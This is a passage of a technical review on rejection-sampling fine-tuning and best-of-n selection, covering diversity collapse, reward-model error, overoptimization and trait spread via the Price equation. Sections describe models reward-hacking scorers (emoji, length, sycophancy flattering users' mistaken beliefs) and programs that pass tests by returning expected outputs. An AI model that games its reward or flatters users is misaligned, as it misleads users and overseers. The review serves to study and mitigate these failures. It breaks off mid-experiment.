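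More variety did not help with hard problems. On the top two difficulty levels of a set of MATH problems, the model trained by rejection sampling scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4. GRPO produced no significant change. The rejection sampling rule chose the shortest correct answer, which selects for brevity as well as correctness, so the result may not apply to a rule that keeps every correct answer.

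### The model learns how varied its data is

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through the published training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's variety. In the preference stage, the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

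| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Their answers therefore contained fewer ideas, although the range of wording stayed stable or grew.

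The fine-tuning data for Think came from two teacher models. Instruct was fine-tuned from the narrowed Think model on answers from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that a range of sources helps, but the two datasets also differed in content and format.

Some of the loss of variety came only from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues recalculated variety among correct answers alone, the share of the loss that remained was 83% for following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for math, 38% for one programming benchmark and less than 10% for another. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* similarly measures variety only among outputs that reach a quality threshold.

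Two other studies appear to disagree about whether more fine-tuning data makes a model's output less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues found that training on more instruction examples made a model's stories more alike in meaning. In released model families, they also found that output variety fell with size among instruction-tuned models but rose with size among base models.

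Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more human responses brought a model's variety closer to that of humans. They divided how often two answers from a model matched by how often two human answers did, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than humans. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four starting models had a typical ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, and enough fine-tuning brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity in code structure, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than humans. Fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1 whether they started above or below it.

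The results agree if fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training data, since human survey responses are more varied than many instruction datasets. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the data's and the model's chances of repeating an answer differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution behind the training data and q is the model's.

In rejection sampling, p is the distribution of selected answers, so the more closely the model fits p, the more it reproduces the narrowing caused by selection. In the example of lists and prose, a model that fit p perfectly would write lists 93.75% of the time. To avoid this, developers can select more varied answers or keep the model from fitting the selected ones too closely.

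### Selecting more varied answers

The simplest remedy, which Dong and colleagues recommend for RAFT, is to raise the sampling temperature and increase n to compensate. Going from temperature 0.7 with n = 8 to temperature 1.0 with n = 32 raised the share of distinct word pairs from 23.0% to 25.8%, and the final reward also rose slightly. They warn that even higher temperatures can produce random symbols and make training unstable.

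Another remedy is to remove near-duplicates. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and discarded the wrong ones. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations and added these to the original human-written data. If 49 of 53 correct solutions use the same equations and the other four each use a different list, this rule cuts the common method's share from 92% to 20%.

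| Model | Correct solutions per problem | Distinct solutions per problem | Accuracy, human data only | Accuracy with added solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA 33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones, and gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorized the human solutions. When they sampled from it at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.7, the number of distinct solutions rose to 4.77, but they did not train on that set.

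Keeping duplicate correct solutions gave similar accuracy but took far more training time, and removing them was better for three of four models. The number of distinct solutions is therefore a better guide to the value of the data than the number of examples. However, it grows slowly, rising for LLaMA 7B from 2.20 with 12 samples to 5.25 with 100. Solutions with trivially different equations, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, also count as distinct.

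Combining the solutions of several models helped more. The four smaller models together supplied an average of 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and training on these raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Training on the combined set also led models to use a wider range of correct calculations on new problems.

Gurung and colleagues had the model plan different approaches before it wrote any solutions. In one version, the model listed several approaches with estimated probabilities, then wrote a solution for each as if it had thought of the approach itself. The table shows results on the hardest problems for the model in two programming benchmarks that supplied no training data:

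| Training data | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The same at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| 64 ordinary samples, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 planned approaches, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| 4 planned approaches, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

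Planning helped far more than raising the temperature or drawing 16 times as many samples, though it required one extra model call per problem. Even incorrect solutions that followed planned approaches worked better than correct ordinary samples. This may be partly because the incorrect-only set is much larger, since most attempts at such hard problems fail.

### Averaging early and late models

Dang and colleagues left the data unchanged and averaged the weights of two versions of the model, one from early in fine-tuning and one from later:

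w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late.

For the math models, the early version came from the end of the first epoch. The averaged model had higher single-answer accuracy than the late version and higher pass@k than the early one. When it answered MATH problems many times and a majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer, it did 5% to 7% better than the late version. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

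Raising the late version's sampling temperature also improved pass@k, but lowered the accuracy of single answers. Ordinary fine-tuning did not match the final averaged model's pass@k at any temperature. Dang and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and note that the method may have other limitations at larger scale.

Springer and colleagues protect variety by adding short descriptions of topic and content to the pre-training documents, so that the model learns to write a description before each text. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to respond to a given description without training it on which descriptions to choose. Models trained this way can lose only a sixth as much variety as models with standard fine-tuning, but the method requires developers to change pre-training.

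## How the scorer's errors become the model's habits

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Selection favors both kinds, and training on the selected answers makes both more common. The harm depends mostly on how large the biggest errors are and whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Quality plus error

Write an answer's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the scorer's error, both measured from the average for the prompt. An error that raises every answer to a prompt equally therefore drops out. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score s, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is

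E[Q | S = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

Suppose quality and scorer error both have variance 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the top score among 16 answers is about 2.5 above average (1.77 × 1.41). Half of that margin is error, so the chosen answer's quality is only about 1.25 above average. A perfect scorer would choose an answer with quality 1.77 above average, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that no selection rule can do better with the same samples.

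A scorer this noisy still ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time. The reward model that Dong and colleagues used for RAFT agreed with human choices about as often, so this much error is realistic.

In this model, drawing more samples keeps raising the winner's quality, but the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. With 64 samples, the winner's quality is 1.66 above average and its score is 3.3 above average.

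### Rare, very large errors

Very strict selection may not improve average quality at all if the scorer occasionally overrates an answer enormously. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a rule that keeps every answer scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. They assume that error and quality are independent and that quality has no upper limit. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a normal distribution, the average quality of the kept answers also rises without limit. If error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common, but quality is not, the average quality of the kept answers falls back to the average for all answers.

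Suppose the threshold is 5. An answer of average quality needs an error of 5 to pass, while an answer with quality 2 needs an error of 3. If errors are normal with variance 1, the better answer is about 4,700 times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, it is only 4.6 times as likely to pass, and raising the threshold to 20 reduces that to 1.4 times. Because good answers are uncommon, average ones then make up most of what passes.

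Best-of-n can fail in a similar way. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a pattern that guarantees the top score, that such answers are of average quality, and that the scorer ranks all other answers perfectly. The winner's expected quality is then 0.999^n times what a perfect scorer would achieve:

| n | Chance that the winner contains the pattern | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
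| 16 | 1.6% | +1.74 |
| 128 | 12% | +2.28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +1.19 |
| 4,000 | 98% | +0.07 |

Quality peaks at about 130 samples, and by 4,000 the gain is almost gone. If answers with the pattern were worse than average, a large n would make the selected answers worse than the model's ordinary ones.

Even light-tailed errors can have this effect if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre answers but scores very good and very bad answers exactly. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, and the gain in quality again disappears as the threshold rises.

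They also looked for heavy tails in open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, and the chat model would almost never write those strings. The errors of these reward models are therefore probably light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. When developers draw 10 to 30 samples per prompt, as Meta did for Llama 3, errors that affect fewer than one answer in 1,000 matter little in a single round.

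### From a bad choice to a habit

When developers use best-of-n only to choose answers for users, they can fix a bad scorer by replacing it, because the model itself has not changed. But fine-tuning on the winning answers trains the scorer's preferences into the model's weights, where they remain even if the scorer is replaced. The developers then have to go back to an earlier version of the model or train the behavior away.

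A consistent scoring error favors answers that share a feature, which the model can learn as a habit during fine-tuning. Random noise in the scores also leads the rule to keep some worse answers, which weakens the improvement, but those answers have nothing in common, so the model doesn't learn a habit from them.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain emoji, and the scorer rates those answers one standard deviation too high although they are no better than the rest. With n = 4, about 20% of the winners contain emoji, and with n = 16, about 34% do. If the error were random noise instead, the share would stay at 10% however large the noise was. The formula S = Q + E includes both kinds of error in E, but only the consistent kind makes the model use more emoji after training on the winners.

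In an early version of their RAFT experiment, Dong and colleagues used a reward model that mistakenly gave higher scores to answers with emoji or the # sign. The trained model soon began to put both in random places in its answers. They noticed because the variety of the selected answers fell quickly. They fixed it by removing the symbols from the selected answers, or deleting the answers that contained them, before training.

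### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of scorer errors in a setting where true quality was easy to check. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then selected answers by the proxy reward and recorded the gold reward.

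For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000. They then tested its prediction with n up to 60,000, and it held.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The gain declines slowly as n increases because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaked at 64 samples, for example, 5 samples would provide three quarters of the peak gain, and it would take about 890,000 to lose all of it.

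Gold reward peaked higher and declined less when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Selection raised gold reward less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think that the β term mostly reflects answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The harder the rule selects, the more of these answers it picks, and the less the proxy's score reflects their quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest a related explanation: the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse.

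Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gain in gold reward. This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a linear fit in M explained 57%. The pattern held when they added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels.

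They also prove an upper limit on the gain in quality for a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), harder selection brings no further benefit from the comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. Developers can't calculate an exact n from the formula because they don't know p.

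Both studies judge quality with a gold reward model, so they miss any error it shares with the proxy models. Neither trained a model on the selected answers, but Dong and colleagues did, on a smaller scale. They ran RAFT with 16 samples per prompt against two weak proxies, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

In both runs, the gold reward rose and then fell. The fall was steep with the smaller proxy and much milder with the larger one. It typically began when the proxy reward leveled off or rose more slowly, and Dong and colleagues recommend stopping training at that point. PPO followed the same pattern and, with the smaller proxy, peaked much lower. A single best-of-16 selection moves a model by at most 1.84 nats, but RAFT selects again in every round, so a moderate n did not prevent the decline.

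### When more samples hurt

The formula for the best-of-n distribution implies that no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. So if the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers is ε, its average error on the winners is at most √n · ε. The average error comes near this limit only if the errors are concentrated on rare answers with high scores.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee that includes this term. They compare best-of-n with a policy that performs the task well. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most

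C/n + √n · ε,

where C is larger when the good policy's answers are rarer under the model. The first term falls as n grows, because good answers are more likely to be among the samples. The second term rises because overrated answers are too. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's error allows about 1.6 times as many samples. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √n.

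In their experiments, they used four reward models to select among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer:

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
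| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Of the two losses, only the one on GSM8K clearly exceeds the margin of error. There, selection with OASST raised accuracy at first, then lowered it as n grew. The largest reward model was not always the best, so developers can't judge from size alone how many samples they can safely use.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that selects less aggressively. It rejects every answer whose reward is below a cutoff and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the rule favors high rewards, so drawing more samples does not make selection more aggressive. With OASST on GSM8K, the rule turned the 5.6% loss into a statistically insignificant gain of 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, it made little difference there.

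The theoretical case against best-of-n also depends on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replace average true reward with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected answer. They prove that if the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure. They agree that too large an n still leads to reward hacking, and offer a variant whose guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

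### Length and flattery

Reward models trained on human comparisons often favor long answers. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Longer answers may be better in the training comparisons, and the reward model extends that pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. Or informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model rewards length itself and selection favors padding. In other experiments, they saw optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, from the RLHF Book, lists answers that are verbose and confident-sounding but no more helpful as one sign that a model is exploiting its reward model.

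Suppose that length and score are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ among the answers to one prompt. The winner is then longer than average by

ρ · M_n standard deviations,

where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With ρ = 0.3 and n = 16, this is 0.53 standard deviations. If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the winners average 232 words. The same formula applies to any trait that varies by degree.

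*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reinforcement learning with reward models trained on three datasets and found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward. Training with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. A judge who also favors long answers will count the extra length as progress.

The effect was much weaker in RAFT. Preferred replies in its training data averaged 154 in length and rejected ones 144, so the reward model may have learned to favor longer replies. Yet RAFT without a KL penalty lengthened the model's answers by at most 11%, and PPO with the same reward model shortened them. However, Dong and colleagues capped answer length, which may have hidden a stronger effect.

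Reward models can also favor sycophancy, meaning answers that tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reward model used to train the company's Claude 2. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. A truthful answer that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

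"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used a reward model to select answers in best-of-n sampling. As n grew, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When the same reward model was instructed to prefer truthful answers, it selected less sycophantic ones. Some of the bias probably came from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, since people also sometimes preferred convincing sycophantic answers to correct ones. A reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would still have this part of the bias.

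### Wrong answers that pass a verifier

A verifier does not rank the answers that pass, so the main question is how many of them are wrong. Let q be the probability that a sampled answer is truly right and f the share of wrong answers that pass. If every right answer passes, the share of wrong answers in the kept data is

(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f).

With a false-pass rate f of 5%, the result depends heavily on the difficulty of the prompt:

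| Chance that an answer is truly right | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 91% |

Drawing more samples does not change the share of each prompt's passing answers that are wrong. Balancing the data by difficulty raises the overall share of wrong answers, because it gives more weight to the prompts whose passing answers are most often wrong. For three prompts with true success rates of 90%, 30% and 2%, about 7% of the data is wrong if developers keep every passing answer. If they collect the same number of passing answers to each prompt, 27% is wrong. If they make the number proportional to the fail rate, as in the Prop2Diff scheme, 43% is wrong. Methods that do the most to restore hard prompts therefore need the most accurate verifiers.

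False passes have several causes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that checks on mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, while unit tests never cover everything a program should do. False passes can also come from luck, since a random guess on a question with five options passes 20% of the time.

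In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind measured how often models reached correct answers to grade-school math problems through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 14.0% contained a reasoning error in the best earlier system, compared with 3.4% in their own best system. Training on final answers alone achieved similar final-answer accuracy, but to get sound reasoning as well, they needed human feedback on individual steps or a reward model that imitated it.

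In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern by difficulty in programming. They took programs that had passed the limited tests of two coding benchmarks and ran more thorough tests on them. Programs from weaker models were more often wrong, as the formula predicts for models with a lower q. If developers keep sampling until a program passes, these false passes limit accuracy no matter how many samples they allow.

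Training on correct answers with faulty reasoning does not always do visible harm. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues generated training solutions with two Google models, which had 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, they could generate three times as many solutions from the smaller model. On MATH, these solutions covered 11% more of the problems, but the rate of faulty reasoning among correct answers was 7% higher. Models trained on them were still more accurate than models trained on the larger model's solutions, and faulty reasoning was no more common in their correct answers.

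In the STaR experiments, by contrast, raising the sampling temperature produced more right answers with bad reasoning and consistently worse models. The studies differ in their models and in how they obtained the extra solutions, so they do not establish a safe rate of false passes. The kind of error may also matter. Unrelated slips act like random noise, but a model can learn a repeated trick, such as writing a program that just returns a known test's expected output.

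### Ensembles, limits and inspection

Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce errors. If the models' errors are independent, averaging four models cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the example where quality and error vary equally, this raises the quality of the best of 16 answers from 1.25 to 1.58. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, four models raise it only to 1.39, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.44. Averaging cannot remove a bias that every model has learned from the same human comparisons.

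Experiments support this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a setup like Gao and colleagues' to test two methods: taking the lowest score in the ensemble, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Both almost eliminated the decline in gold reward under best-of-n. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when the models differed from pre-training onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar mistakes.

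Combining verifiers works the same way. If two independent checks each pass 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% pass both. If 5% of sampled answers are correct, requiring both checks cuts the share of wrong answers in the kept data from 49% to about 4.5%. Two sets of unit tests that overlook the same cases would help much less.

Developers can also limit n. The curve measured by Gao and colleagues is flat near its peak, so using somewhat too few samples lowers quality only a little. Finding the peak requires a better measure of quality than the scorer, such as human ratings of the winners at several values of n. A limit on n applies only to one round of selection.

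Another option is to keep the model close to its starting point. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that had become more likely than it was under the original model. With n = 8, the largest penalty lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029 and hardly changed perplexity. They did not test whether the penalty reduced reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping training earlier did. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

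One advantage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is that developers can read the training data before they use it. They can check whether a trait is more common among the kept answers than among all the samples. In one RAFT batch, with 2,048 kept answers, chance variation in a trait that normally appears in 10% of answers is about 0.7 percentage points, so an increase of 2 points would stand out. This check works only for traits that someone thinks to measure, but a general measure of variety can catch others, as it did with emoji.

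### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues argue that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful. Their proofs cover policy gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting. They identify two kinds of harmless error. One is a wrong reward that is still below the model's average, if the answer is not among the best. The other is a wrong reward for an answer the model is very unlikely to give.

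Best-of-n selection limits the effect of some scorer errors. If the scorer misjudges a poor answer but still ranks it below the winner, the selected data does not change. An answer that the model samples with probability q wins with probability at most nq, so errors on very rare answers are harmless while n is small. This protection disappears as n grows.

A policy gradient method can spend a long time making a common, mediocre answer more likely before it moves on to a rarer and better one. Shang and colleagues prove that a scorer error that gives the mediocre answer too low a reward can speed up learning by steering the model away from it. They also show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

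Best-of-n gives developers less reason to want a scorer that underrates mediocre answers. It selects the better answer whenever that answer is among the samples, however common the mediocre one is. When the better answer is missing, underrating the mediocre one can cause a worse one to be selected. A threshold rule is closer to the case Shang and colleagues describe, because a mediocre answer that passes can fill the training data. Scoring it below the threshold leaves only the better answers, and leaves no answers to prompts where the model never found a better one.

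## Why traits that nobody scored can spread

Filtering with a scorer that makes no mistakes can still change traits the scorer doesn't measure. If a model's correct answers happen to contain more emoji than its wrong ones, a filter for correctness raises the share of emoji in the training data. The share also rises if the prompts that supply the most data are ones the model tends to answer with emoji. An equation from evolutionary biology separates these two effects.

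### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Here the population is the set of all prompt–completion pairs. Let p(x, y) be the probability of prompt x with completion y before selection, and q(x, y) its probability in the selected data. The weight that selection gives the pair is w = q/p, and these weights average 1. Let s(x, y) be the amount of some trait in the pair, such as 1 if the answer contains emoji and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average in the selected data is E[w·s], with the average taken over the original population, so selection changes the trait by

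E[w·s] − E[s] = E[w·s] − E[w]·E[s] = Cov(w, s).

The scorer affects this formula only through w, so a trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to get larger weights. The scorer may favor the trait itself or something else that accompanies it. If no sampled answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot create it.

Price's full equation has a second term, E[w·Δs], for offspring that differ from their parents. An answer copied into a training set keeps its traits, so this term is normally zero, but it matters when developers edit the selected answers. Removing emoji from answers, as Dong and colleagues did, changes the trait value s, while deleting the answers that contain emoji changes the fitness w.

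The selection rule determines the weights. In the table, P(x) is the share of a prompt's completions that pass, C(x) is the chance that at least one of its samples passes, and a bar marks an average over prompts.

| Rule | Weight of a completion | Average weight within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n | n · F(y)^(n−1) | 1 |
| Everything above a threshold, including top-K-overall | 1/P̄ if it passes, otherwise 0 | P(x)/P̄ |
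| One passing answer per solved prompt | C(x)/(C̄ · P(x)) if it passes, otherwise 0 | C(x)/C̄ |

A trait's covariance with the selection weights can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, which limits how far one round of selection can shift the trait's average. For best-of-n, the weights have a standard deviation of (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). One round can therefore move a trait's average by at most 1.13 of the trait's standard deviations when n = 4, and by at most 2.69 when n = 16. For a global rule that keeps one answer in 16, the limit is 3.87.

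### Spread within prompts and between prompts

The covariance splits into two parts. Write W(x) for the average weight of a prompt's completions and S(x) for the trait's average among them. Then

Cov(w, s) = E_x[Cov(w, s | x)] + Cov_x(W(x), S(x)).

The first part measures whether selection favors the trait among answers to the same prompt. The second measures whether prompts whose answers tend to have the trait supply more of the data. If every prompt contributes equally, W(x) is 1 for all of them, and the second part is zero because a constant has no covariance with anything. Best-of-n meets this condition unless developers add a minimum score that removes some winners.

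Under a global rule, the second, between-prompt part is generally not zero. In Lambert's matrix, keeping the top five answers overall gives the five prompts average weights of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the between-prompt part is (S₃ − S₅)/5. If every answer to prompt 3 contains emoji and no answer to prompt 5 does, the change in the prompt mix alone adds 20 percentage points to the share of answers with emoji.

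Suppose half of a company's prompts are chatty, with emoji in 60% of the model's answers, and half are technical, with emoji in 5%. Overall, 32.5% of answers contain emoji. A global rule that keeps only answers to chatty prompts raises this to 60%, even if emoji have no effect on which answers it picks for any one prompt. The rule may remove the technical answers because of an accidental offset in their scores rather than a difference in quality.

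A smaller gap in pass rates still has a large effect. If 80% of chatty answers and 20% of technical ones pass a threshold, the share of answers with emoji rises to 49%.

The two parts can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose the scorer slightly dislikes emoji:

| Prompts | Answers with emoji that pass | Answers without emoji that pass | Emoji before selection | Emoji after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
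| Chatty | 60% | 80% | 60% | 52.9% |
| Technical | 15% | 20% | 5% | 3.8% |
| All | – | – | 32.5% | 41.9% |

Emoji become rarer in answers to each kind of prompt but more common in the training set as a whole, an example of Simpson's paradox. The within-prompt effect lowers the emoji rate by 5.7 points, while the between-prompt effect raises it by 15.1 points.

With a verifier, the same mechanism changes how common a trait is when that trait varies with problem difficulty. Suppose three problems have pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, and the model's answers to them average 200, 400 and 900 tokens, whether right or wrong. The average length across all samples is 500 tokens. Keeping every correct answer lowers the average to 261, even though the verifier ignores length, because most correct answers come from the easy problem. Keeping correct answers in proportion to each problem's fail rate,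 as Tong and colleagues do in their Prop2Diff scheme, raises the average to 664.

Developers can calculate the between-prompt and within-prompt parts before training. They need the trait's average over all samples, its average over all samples with each prompt weighted by the number of kept answers it contributes, and its average over the kept answers. In the Simpson's paradox example, these are 32.5%, 47.6% and 41.9%. The change from the first average to the second is the between-prompt part, a rise of 15.1 percentage points, and the change from the second to the third is the within-prompt part, a fall of 5.7 points.

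### From the training data to the model

All of this describes the training data. The model's behavior after fine-tuning also depends on how the training generalizes, and the two parts of the covariance are likely to generalize differently.

The fine-tuning loss, −log π(y | x), depends on how probable an answer is given its prompt. It doesn't train the model to predict which prompts will come. If the kept answers to a prompt are a random sample of the model's own answers at temperature 1, the expected gradient is zero:

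Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In the first emoji example, 60% of the kept answers to chatty prompts contain emoji, which is how often the model already used them there. Training on those answers creates no direct pressure toward more. In the Simpson's paradox example, a model that learned the data perfectly would use fewer emoji with both kinds of prompt, even though its training set contains more of them than the original samples did.

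The mix of prompts matters more when a model is trained on another model's answers, as with Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and the smaller Llama 2 models, because it is still learning its style from the data. If nearly all the examples are chatty, it may well carry the emoji over to technical questions, for which it has seen few or no examples. Even a model trained on its own answers can change in this way if developers repeat a small set of examples until it overfits.

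Nobody can yet predict this kind of spillover well. A research group fine-tuned models toward and away from each of 24 behavioral tendencies and measured the effect on all the others. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, megasilverfist (2026) reports that the group then invited outsiders to predict the results. The best entries reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the measured changes, and the highest possible score was about 0.85. These predictions were better than chance, but a developer who knows exactly which traits are over-represented in the data still has a poor idea of what else will change.

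### Trait hitchhiking in reinforcement learning

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. They compare this to animal breeding, where Soviet geneticists who bred foxes only for tameness also got floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. In their version of the equation, w is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before.

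The first test was a simulation that trained a policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates on 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when this correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, even though the rewards were identical. The equation reproduced these changes exactly because it is an identity and every answer could be enumerated. An estimate from only 64 sampled answers per update still ended within about 0.005 of the true change.

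The second test relied on samples because a language model has far too many possible answers to enumerate. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs.

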